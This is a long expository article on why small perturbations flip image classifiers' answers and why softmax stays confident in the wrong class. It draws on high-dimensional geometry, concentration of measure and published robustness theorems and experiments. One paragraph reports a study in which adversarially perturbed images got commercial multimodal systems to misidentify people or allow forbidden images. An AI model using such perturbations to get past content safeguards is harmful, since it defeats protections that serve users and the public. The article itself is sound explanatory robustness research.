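# How high-dimensional geometry lets small perturbations change a classifier's answer, and why softmax is confident in the wrong one

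## Classifiers, decision regions and small perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it. With images, the alteration is often too faint to see. A network that classified the original photograph correctly gives the altered copy an unrelated label, often with near certainty. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and one family of proposed explanations is geometric. An image made of thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where distance and volume behave differently than in three dimensions.

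### Images as points, classes as regions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. If each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), the image is a point in the cube [0,1]^D, where D = 3,072. This cube contains every possible image of that size and is called the input space. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of this size in ten classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes. For ImageNet, a far larger collection, networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so D = 150,528. Photographs take up very little of either cube, so a point picked at random looks like television static.

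A neural network classifier turns the point x into one score for each class, called a logit. With K classes, the logits are z_1 to z_K, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. Every point in the cube gets an answer, even an image of random static, because "none of these" is not normally one of the classes. The classifier therefore divides the whole cube into decision regions, one for each class. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where their logits are tied for largest. The difference between these two logits, called the logit gap, is zero on the boundary and changes sign across it.

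Most classifiers also convert the logits into numbers that look like probabilities, using the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax's outputs are positive and sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest output is the confidence, here 67%. The outputs depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it doesn't move the decision boundaries. On a boundary the two largest outputs are equal, so neither can exceed one half.

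Trained networks are usually much more confident than that. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network's confidence on CIFAR-10 is often 95% or more, while networks trained against attacks average 60% to 70% on the test images they classify correctly.

### How small is small?

A perturbation is a list of D changes, one for each coordinate, and there is more than one way to measure its size. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

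For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is an L-infinity norm of 8/255. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 values can move by up to eight steps, about 3% of its range. If every value moves the full eight steps, the perturbation's L2 length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

To see how short that is, take two points uniformly at random in the cube. The expected squared difference in each coordinate is 1/6, so the expected squared distance is D/6 = 512, and the two points lie about 22.6 apart. The attacker's whole budget is a thirteenth of that. (Photographs are not uniformly random points, so 22.6 is a yardstick for the cube and not for the data.)

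Researchers also set limits in the L2 norm, which allows different perturbations. The usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, as Bunzel (2026) records in *VanillaBench*, a survey of networks trained to resist attack. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single coordinate by half its range, which would exceed the L-infinity limit. Spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, the same L2 distance changes each by little more than two steps out of 255. For ImageNet the usual L-infinity limit is 4/255, half the one for CIFAR-10, but each image has 49 times as many values, so the L2 length of a perturbation can reach about 6.1.

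Neither norm is a good measure of how different two pictures look to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. They then added random noise with the same L2 norm to the original, and the noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. Norms are popular because they are easy to compute and because, when the limit on the change is small enough, we can reasonably assume that the picture still shows the same thing.

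### Three definitions of an adversarial example

That assumption matters because the literature has three definitions of an adversarial example, and they agree only where it holds. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes them. Here f(x) is the class that the classifier gives to x, c(x) is the true label (for example, what people would call the picture), and x′ is the altered input, which must lie within the size limit.

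| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | yes |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | no |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | yes |

The error-region definition requires x′ to be in the error set, the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect classifier has an empty error set, so it has no adversarial examples under this definition. It can still have them under the other two definitions, wherever an input is so close to a real border between classes that a small change alters both the correct answer and the classifier's answer.

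If the classifier is right about the original, the prediction change and corrupted instance conditions are equivalent. If the perturbation also leaves the true label unchanged, all three conditions are equivalent. Both assumptions nearly always hold for an accurate classifier and small perturbations. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the three conditions as almost equivalent in practice.

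In theory, the number of changes needed to alter a classifier's answer can be very different from the number needed to make its answer wrong. Diochnos and colleagues studied a case where the inputs are random strings of bits and the true rule is "yes if every bit on a certain list is 1". Suppose the true list has 5 bits, but a learning algorithm has settled on a list of 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, which makes the rule look very robust. But reaching an input that the rule gets wrong takes at most 6 flips on average. The learned rule answers "no" to almost every input, so its answer rarely changes, and the attacker only has to alter the input so that the correct answer is "yes".

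Something similar happens with real classifiers when the size limit is large. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and networks hardened against attack still classified it as a 3. They also examined a network whose answer was mathematically guaranteed not to change under any alteration of up to 0.4 per pixel, for 87% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. Within that limit, they made digits that people read as a different numeral. The network's answer matched people's on 60% of the digits made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. The guarantee was sound, but it covered only whether the network's answer changed, and 0.4 per pixel is enough to turn one digit into another. The CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about thirteen times smaller, so it is much safer to assume there that the correct label stays the same.

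### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and still gets right under every perturbation within the limit. There are too many perturbations to check one by one. With 8-bit colour, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 permitted settings within eight steps of the original, so a single photograph can have up to roughly 10^3,780 permitted versions.

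Researchers instead run attacks, which are algorithms that search for a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and count an input as robust if every attack fails. But a failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists. The measured share of robust inputs is therefore an upper bound on the true share, and adding a stronger attack can lower the measured share but never raise it. Stronger attacks have lowered published figures many times. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, gave lower figures than the original publications in almost all the cases where it was tried. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robustness, uses it as the standard test.

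RobustBench also accepts attacks designed for a particular model, and lists the best known estimate of robust accuracy beside the standard AutoAttack figure. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 leaderboard from April 2026, one network has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% after a further attack that works around an operation the network's designers had added. The lower figure puts it below a network with 73.71% on both measures.

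Those are the best results on the leaderboard. In Salvatore and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0%. The 98 defended networks in Bunzel's survey, which used adversarial training (training on attacked images), averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.44% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is also an average over test inputs, so it measures how many fail within the limit but not how easily each one fails. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a score of 90% at some limit gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, some of which may be misclassified after a far smaller change.

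### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. By 2004 researchers had noted that spammers could get past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which named adversarial examples, described something stranger, because the altered input looked the same as the original.

Given an image and a wrong class, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output that class while keeping the altered image inside the cube. The search succeeded on every sample they tried. They made AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classify assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps out of 255. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes left no images correctly classified,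 while much larger random noise, strong enough to make the digits hard to read, still left about half of them correct. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never hits, but that are scattered so densely that there is one near virtually every test image.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the search was hardly necessary. Their fast gradient sign attack takes one step, moving every pixel value by the same small amount up or down, whichever increases the network's error. A step of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, take a panda for a gibbon. They also recorded how confident the networks were in their mistakes:

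| Network and data | Step per value | Attacked inputs misclassified | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (a deep network), MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The steps in the table are large by later standards. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that 0.25 was reasonable for MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 step applies to rescaled pixel values, so it cannot be compared directly with 8/255.

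Newer systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed images using only publicly available image models and a technique about ten years old, then submitted them to commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Across hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify a person or allow a forbidden image, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the system and the task.

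### Two puzzles

The first thing to explain is why wrong regions are close to almost every image but hard to reach by chance. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can move an image at most 1.74 in a cube where random points lie 22.6 apart. For an undefended network, that is enough to reach a wrong class from practically every test image, but a random step of the same length seldom reaches one.

The other question is why the classifier is so confident in the wrong class. At the boundary between two classes, their probabilities are equal, so neither can exceed 50%. An altered image classified with 97% confidence is therefore well past the boundary in terms of logits, even though its pixels have barely changed.

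An explanation of why small perturbations change a classifier's answer need not explain its confidence in the wrong one, or vice versa. A classifier could in principle have wrong regions all around its inputs but only 40% confidence inside them. It could also have high confidence in its wrong regions but few of them within reach of a small perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something close to this second case when they trained a maxout network on both clean and adversarially perturbed digits. Its error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

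## Thin shells and corners: volume and distance in many dimensions

The same formulas apply to balls and cubes in three dimensions and in 3,072. But the number of dimensions, D, appears in them as an exponent and under square roots, so when D is in the thousands the results are very different from what you would expect from a drawing. Most of these results come from multiplying or adding something 3,072 times.

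### Almost all the volume is near the surface

Scaling every length in a D-dimensional body by a factor of c multiplies its volume by c^D. Hsu notes in *Volumes in high-dimensional space* that this holds for any shape. In three dimensions, shrinking every length by 0.1% removes about 0.3% of the volume. When D = 3,072, it removes about 95%, because 0.999^3,072 is about 0.046. With the same D, shrinking every length by 1% leaves about 4 × 10^-14 of the volume.

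The cube [0,1]^D shows why. If we shrink it by 0.1% towards its centre, the points left inside are those whose coordinates all lie between 0.0005 and 0.9995. A random coordinate has a 99.9% chance of falling in that range, but a random point is in the smaller cube only if all 3,072 of its coordinates do. Similarly, if we choose each of the 3,072 values in a digital image at random from the 256 brightness levels, an average of 24 will be exactly 0 or 255. The chance that none will be is about 3 × 10^-11, so an image of random static almost certainly lies on the edge of the pixel range in some coordinate.

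Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies in a thin shell just under its surface. An exercise in Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) is to prove that more than 99% of the volume of a D-dimensional unit ball lies within 5/D of its surface. For D = 3,072, that distance is 0.16% of the radius.

### Random lengths, distances and angles

A Gaussian vector is a list of D independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is the sum of D squares that average 1 each, so it averages D, and the length is close to √D, or 55.4 when D = 3,072. Each square has a variance of 2, so the standard deviation of the sum is √(2D), or about 78.4. But when the length is near 55.4, a change of 78.4 in the squared length changes the length by only about 78.4/(2 × 55.4), or 0.71. This spread doesn't grow with D, because the standard deviation of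 the sum and the length are both proportional to √D. For a vector the size of an ImageNet picture, the length is about 388, and its standard deviation is still about 0.71.

Vershynin explains that high-dimensional Gaussian vectors almost never land near the origin, even though their probability density is highest there, because that region has almost no volume. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 in each value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74 nearly every time, varying by only about 0.02.

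Distances between random points behave the same way. The distance between two uniformly random points in the cube averages about 22.6, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard deviation follows from adding up the variances of the 3,072 squared differences. Almost every pair of random points is between 22 and 23.4 apart.

These calculations assume independent coordinates, but Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved a similar result without that assumption. It covers all log-concave distributions, a family that includes bell curves and uniform distributions on convex bodies (bodies without dents or holes). Once such a distribution is rescaled to have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, most of its mass lies in a shell whose width is at most a constant times its radius divided by √D. Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the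 sharp thin-shell inequality*, give the best possible constant, with a proof found by GPT-5.6 Pro. For a convex body rescaled this way, their bound means that a random point's distance from the centre typically differs from √D by no more than 2, whatever D is.

Photographs don't follow a log-concave distribution, even approximately. Under such a distribution, the midpoint between two images is at least as likely as the less likely of the two. But the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which is typically much less likely than either photograph.

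Angles also become predictable. We can represent two random directions by vectors of length 1 and rotate the space so that the first vector points along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's D coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/D. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√D, or 0.018, and the angle is typically within a degree or so of a right angle. Much larger cosines are extremely rare. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) shows that the share of directions whose cosine with a given direction is at least t is at most (1 − t²)^(D/2), for t up to about 0.7. For t = 0.1, that is at most about one direction in five million.

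This near-orthogonality partly explains why random noise is so much weaker than an attack. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies 0.5 away from a photograph. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can reach it with a step of length 0.5. A typical random step moves only 0.018 of its length along that direction, and half the time it moves away from the boundary. A random step would typically have to be about 28 long to move 0.5 towards the boundary, which is more than the distance between two random points in the cube.

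Near-orthogonality also means that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near any one flat slice through its centre, even though nearly all of it is far from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of volume 1 has a radius of about 13.4, yet Ball calculates that about 96% of its volume lies within 0.5 of a given slice. A point's distance from the slice is a single coordinate, typically about 0.24 in size, and 3,072 coordinates of that size give a distance from the centre of about 13.4.

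### The shell of an irregular region

A decision region can have any shape, and a shrunken copy of an irregular region may touch or cross the original's surface. To bound the volume that lies deep inside such a region, we need the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. For two sets A and B, let A + B be the set of all points that we can get by adding a point of A to a point of B. The inequality is

vol(A + B)^(1/D) ≥ vol(A)^(1/D) + vol(B)^(1/D)

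Let the deep part of a region R be all the points of R at least a distance e from its surface. If we add a ball of radius e to the deep part, the result still fits inside R. So by the inequality, the Dth root of R's volume is at least the Dth root of the deep part's volume plus the Dth root of the ball's volume.

Let r be the radius of a ball with the same volume as R. The Dth root of a ball's volume is proportional to its radius, so the small ball's root is e/r times R's. Dividing through by R's root gives

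(volume of the deep part / volume of R)^(1/D) ≤ 1 − e/r

The share of R that lies deeper than e is therefore at most (1 − e/r)^D. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) applies this argument to the decision regions of a classifier whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1.

For the whole unit cube, r is about 13.4. A region that fills a tenth of the cube has almost the same r, because the 3,072nd root of a tenth is 0.999. Even for a region that fills a billionth of the cube, r is about 13.3. The bounds below are for a region as large as the whole cube, and for these smaller regions they are nearly the same or slightly lower. The middle column gives the bound for a region of volume 1 in three dimensions, where r is 0.62.

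| Depth e (L2 distance) | Largest possible share deeper than e, D = 3 | Largest possible share deeper than e, D = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 10^-10 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2 × 10^-51 |

At least about half the volume of any region in this cube is within 1/255, or 0.0039, of the region's surface. That is the distance an image moves when one pixel value changes by one brightness step. The bound is exact for a ball, and other shapes of the same volume have even less volume far from the surface. In the cube itself, the fraction of the volume more than 0.1 from the surface is 0.8^3,072, or about 10^-298.

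The bound doesn't show that nearly every input is next to a wrong class, because part of a region's surface is the edge of the pixel range, with no other class beyond it. A classifier that gives every image the same label has one region, the whole cube. Nearly all of the cube's volume is close to its surface, yet no perturbation can change the classifier's answer. A second example is a classifier that labels images only by whether the first pixel value is above 0.5. All but a fraction 10^-10 of each region's volume lies within 0.1 of the region's surface, but only 20% lies within 0.1 of the other class.

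A stronger conclusion requires an inequality for the boundary between classes alone, excluding the outer edge of the space. The surface of a sphere has no edge, and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that nearly every point of a large enough class on it is close to the class boundary. For convex bodies, which do have an edge, *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) proves a lower bound on the area of the boundary inside the body, with a constant that doesn't depend on D.

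The other limitation is that these are shares of volume, so they apply to points spread evenly through a region. Photographs are not spread evenly, and they take up so little of the cube that all the photographs of a class could in principle lie in the deep part of its region, however small that part is. Pal and colleagues use the same bound to show that if a classifier withstands perturbations of size e on nearly all the data, then nearly all the data of at least one class must lie in the deep part of that class's region, whose volume shrinks exponentially as D grows. They suggest that natural images may well be concentrated this way, since people recognise them reliably despite small changes.

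The proof avoids the problem of the edge by assuming that all the data lie well inside the input space. Ordinary images don't meet this assumption in the pixel cube, because any image with a fully black or white value lies exactly on the edge.

### What the corners of a cube are like

In a unit cube with D dimensions, the centre of each face is 0.5 from the cube's centre, whatever the value of D. The corners are √D/2 away, which is 0.87 in three dimensions and 27.7 in 3,072.

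A random point is far from both the centre and every corner. Its squared distance from the centre averages D/12, which is 256 for D = 3,072, so the distance is about 16, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The nearest corner is also about 16 away. A random coordinate's distance from 0.5 and its distance from the nearer end of the range are both uniform between 0 and 0.5, so the two squared distances have the same average. But the nearest face is typically less than 0.0002 away, because with 3,072 coordinates at least one is nearly sure to be almost 0 or almost 1.

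The corners are very narrow. A small disc centred on a corner of a square has a quarter of its area inside the square, and a small ball centred on a corner of an ordinary cube has an eighth of its volume inside the cube. In D dimensions the share is 2^-D, because D faces meet at the corner and each one cuts the remaining piece in half. With D = 3,072, the share is about 10^-925. The same fraction of directions lead into the cube, so a small step from the corner in a random direction would almost certainly leave it.

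A decision region could also have corners where many of its boundaries meet. Far fewer than 3,072 boundaries would be enough to make such a corner narrow. If 20 flat boundaries met at right angles, only about one in a million random directions from the corner would lead into the region. Finding out whether trained networks have such corners near real images requires measurement, because the geometry of the cube doesn't determine it.

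John D. Cook's post *Is most volume in the corners or not?* explains that the common claim that most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is in its corners is true or false depending on what "corner" means. The corners' share of the volume goes to one as D grows if they are everything outside the largest ball that fits in the cube, but to zero if they are only the regions near the vertices. In a drawing of a square, the two definitions cover roughly the same regions.

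In 3,072 dimensions, the largest ball that fits in the unit cube has a radius of 0.5 and a volume of about 10^-4,390, so by the first definition practically the whole cube is corner. The second definition counts only the parts of the cube within 0.5 of a vertex. Each of the 2^D vertices contributes 2^-D of a ball of that radius, so together these parts have the volume of one ball, again about 10^-4,390, and almost none of the cube is corner. When Ball writes that the cube's volume "tends to lie in its corners", he means that the cube extends much farther from its centre in the directions that contain most of its volume than it does towards the middle of a face.

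Another well-known puzzle has given high-dimensional spheres a reputation for being spiky. The version in *Counterintuitive properties of high-dimensional spaces* uses a cube of side 2, with a ball of radius 1 centred on every corner and one more ball in the middle, just large enough to touch the others. The corners are √D from the centre, so the middle ball has a radius of √D − 1. This radius is 0.41 in two dimensions and 1 in four, where the ball touches the faces of the cube. In five or more dimensions, the ball extends beyond the faces.

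All the points on a ball's surface are the same distance from its centre in any number of dimensions, so the middle ball does not grow spikes that poke through the cube's faces. As dimensions are added, the cube's corners move away from its centre while the centres of its faces stay where they were. Scaled to the unit cube with D = 3,072, the middle ball has a radius of 27.2, so it extends far beyond the faces, 0.5 from the centre, and stops just short of the corners at 27.7. Since random points of the cube are only about 16 from the centre, the ball contains nearly all of the cube.

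The post therefore calls cubes spiky, which is closer to the truth, but drawing one as a star with long thin points would still be misleading. A cube is convex, so the straight line between any two of its corners stays inside it, leaving no gaps between the "spikes".

### Why the choice of norm matters

An L-infinity limit also confines the perturbed images to a cube. If each value can change by up to 8/255, the cube has sides of 16/255 and is centred on the original photograph, though the edge of the pixel range may cut some of it off. Its faces are 0.031 from the photograph and its corners are 1.74 away, which is √D, or about 55, times as far. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255, as the fast gradient sign attack does, moves the image directly to a corner.

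An L2 limit allows a round ball instead. The L2 ball with the same volume as this cube has a radius of 0.84, larger than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, but comparing volumes is a poor guide to which images each limit permits. A random point in the L-infinity cube has an L2 length of about 1.0, with very little spread, so practically all of the cube lies outside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. A random point in that ball has roughly a one in five chance of lying in the cube, because usually at least one of its 3,072 values has moved by more than eight steps.

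A guarantee in one norm therefore gives only a weak guarantee in the other. An L2 guarantee of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of about two brightness steps. An L-infinity guarantee of 8/255 covers an L2 distance of 0.031, because an attacker could put the entire L2 change into one value.

How much the choice of norm matters depends on which way the boundary faces. Suppose two flat boundaries are both at an L2 distance of 0.5 from a photograph. One is perpendicular to a single pixel axis, so the attacker has to change that pixel value by half its range, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. The other is perpendicular to a diagonal of the cube, and the attacker can reach it by changing every value by 0.5/√D, or 0.009, less than a third of the limit. Although their L2 distances are equal, the first boundary is about 55 times farther away than the second in the L-infinity norm.

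A defence that moves boundaries away from the data in one norm may bring them closer in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, prove a tradeoff between robustness under different norms.

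## Why a small error set can lie near almost every input

A classifier that is right 99% of the time has an error set containing 1% of the data. In many high-dimensional spaces, a set of that size lies close to almost every point, whatever its shape. This follows from concentration of measure. If a set contains at least half the points in such a space, almost all the others lie within a distance of it that is short compared with the distance between two random points. The same is true of much smaller sets if the distance is slightly longer.

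### A cap that nearly reaches the equator

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the errors cover a fixed share of that surface but can be placed anywhere on it. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere implies that the area within any given distance of the errors is smallest when they form a cap, the part of the surface that a flat cut slices off.

On an ordinary sphere, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends 11 degrees from its pole. In 500 dimensions, it extends 84 degrees, almost to the equator. A point's height above the equator is a single coordinate, and on a sphere of radius 1 its standard deviation is 1/√500, or about 0.045. Heights follow a bell curve almost exactly, and the top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins at a height of about 0.104.

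Since nearly all the points are close to the equator, their average distance from the cap is also about 0.10. For other error rates and dimensions, the largest possible average distance to the nearest error is approximately

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √D

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this bound for any classifier, up to a constant factor, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They also simulated caps and found the formula accurate without the factor.

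| Error rate | Φ⁻¹(accuracy) | Distance, D = 500 | Distance, D = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One in 10^20 | 9.26 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so these distances are small by comparison. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance.

### The concentric-spheres experiment

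Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to tell which of two spheres with the same center a point came from. Each point is a list of 500 numbers, drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, so its distance from the center always gives the answer. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and trained on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

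They then searched for errors with an attack that stays on the sphere. Each step moves the point in the direction that increases the network's loss, then rescales it to its original length, so any error the attack finds is a data point that could have turned up in the test. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

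Flat slices through the input space show how 20 million samples could miss these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary is close to a perfect circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network classifies the entire outer circle as part of the inner sphere. Slices like the second make up a vanishingly small part of the space.

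A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would contain about 3 in 100,000 of the sphere's points, so 10 million samples would have hit it roughly 300 times. The network's error set is just as close but must be far smaller, so its errors are more scattered than they would be in a cap of the same size. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, ranging from a very simple design to an eight-layer one with 29 million parameters. But whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that rate.

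With 100 dimensions, the average distance levelled off at about 0.7, and with fewer than 100, the attack eventually found no errors.

The simplest design allows us to see the errors in the algebra. Its hidden units square their inputs and the network adds up the results. After a rotation of the axes, it assigns a point z to the outer sphere if

α_1 z_1² + α_2 z_2² + … + α_500 z_500² > 1

The boundary is an ellipsoid, and the network classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If a coefficient is above 1, part of the inner sphere lies outside the ellipsoid, and if one is below 0.59, part of the outer sphere lies inside it.

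With an unlimited supply of training points, the network learned coefficients that were all in the right range. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the supply to 1 million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were out of range. They estimated its error rate at about 10^-20. (A caption in the same paper gives 394 coefficients and 10^-11.)

The network can be so accurate despite so many wrong coefficients because random points average them out. On the inner sphere every z_i² averages 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and the ones that are too high offset the ones that are too low. A bad coefficient causes an error only at a point with an unusually large share of its length along that axis. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but an attacker can search for one.

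More training did not necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues set one network's coefficients to correct values and kept training it, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because training minimises the average loss, which such rare errors hardly affect.

Whether error rates explain adversarial examples in real images is much less clear. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of the digits by cutting off the extreme end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average digit is 6.59 away from this set. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why the network's errors are so close, since a classifier with about the same accuracy could have errors about five times farther away.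 Unlike the sphere, which is equally wide in every direction, MNIST is stretched along a few directions and thin along most others. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the geometry of spheres probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

### Theorems for other kinds of data

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version of this argument for any space with concentration of measure, not just the sphere. Suppose that 99% of all points lie within a distance b of any set containing at least half the points, and that the error set contains slightly more than 1% of the points.

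At least half of all points must lie within b of an error. If they didn't, more than half would be farther away, and 99% of the space would lie within b of those points. The errors are all farther than b from them, so errors could make up at most 1% of the space, but we assumed they make up more than 1%. The same property applies to the points within b of an error, since they make up at least half of the space, so 99% of all points lie within 2b of an error. On the sphere with D = 500, b is 0.10, so an attacker can reach an error from 99% of the points with a step of at most 0.21.

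This covers Gaussian data, points spread evenly through a cube, and lists of n independent symbols, where changing on the order of √n symbols is enough. The constants are worse than those from an exact isoperimetric inequality. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images have the property.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves a theorem for the pixel cube that applies even to a classifier with no errors. The attacker has to reach an input that the classifier doesn't assign to the original class. If that class's region fills at most half the cube, the rest of the cube is large enough for concentration to apply directly.

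The theorem assumes that the density of the class is bounded. Let U be its highest value, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1. Then the probability that a random input from the class is already misclassified, or lies within an L2 distance e of a different region, is at least

1 − U × exp(−πe²) / (2πe)

(The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it from the proof.)

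For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability of at least 99.3%. The formula doesn't include the dimension D, but random points in the cube get farther apart as D grows. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, they are about 22.6 apart.

The same formula holds for the L-infinity norm but is weak there. At 8/255 it gives a number below zero, which guarantees nothing. No theorem of this kind could do much better, because it would also have to hold for a classifier that only checks whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker limited to 8/255 can change that classifier's answer on only 6% of evenly spread inputs.

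Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. If that class fills a fraction V of the cube, the extra distance is at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). This bound is 0.86 for a tenth of the cube and 1.5 for a thousandth, so under the theorem's assumptions, targeting a specific class adds little distance.

At a distance of 1, the formula guarantees something only if U is below about 145, which requires a class to be spread over at least 1/145 of the cube. Suppose instead that every pixel value of a class stays within an interval covering 90% of its range, which is a far milder restriction than real photographs obey. The class then fits into 0.9^3,072 of the cube, or about 10^-141. U must therefore be at least 10^140, and the formula guarantees nothing for distances below about 10.

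Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption, which allows the images to occupy a tiny part of the cube. They supposed that a generator produces each image from a random Gaussian vector, and that a small change to the vector makes only a small change to the image. The vectors have concentration of measure, and the generator's smoothness means the images do too. If changing the vector by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, then more than 80% of images lie within 2L of a different class. This holds for any classifier that assigns no more than half the images to one class.

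Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that for a quarter of images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length must be enough to change the answer. In their tests, changing the answer for the most easily attacked quarter of images took perturbations of about 0.02% of the image's length on two ordinary networks and 0.2% on an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore allows classifiers 50 times more robust than the best one they tested. They also argued that if people do withstand small perturbations, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can be a good model of natural images.

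### Data that escape the theorems

Pal and colleagues used a volume argument to show that a robust classifier is possible only if at least one class is confined to an exponentially small volume. They also gave conditions under which a robust classifier must exist. They call confined data "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call a distribution of this kind localised.

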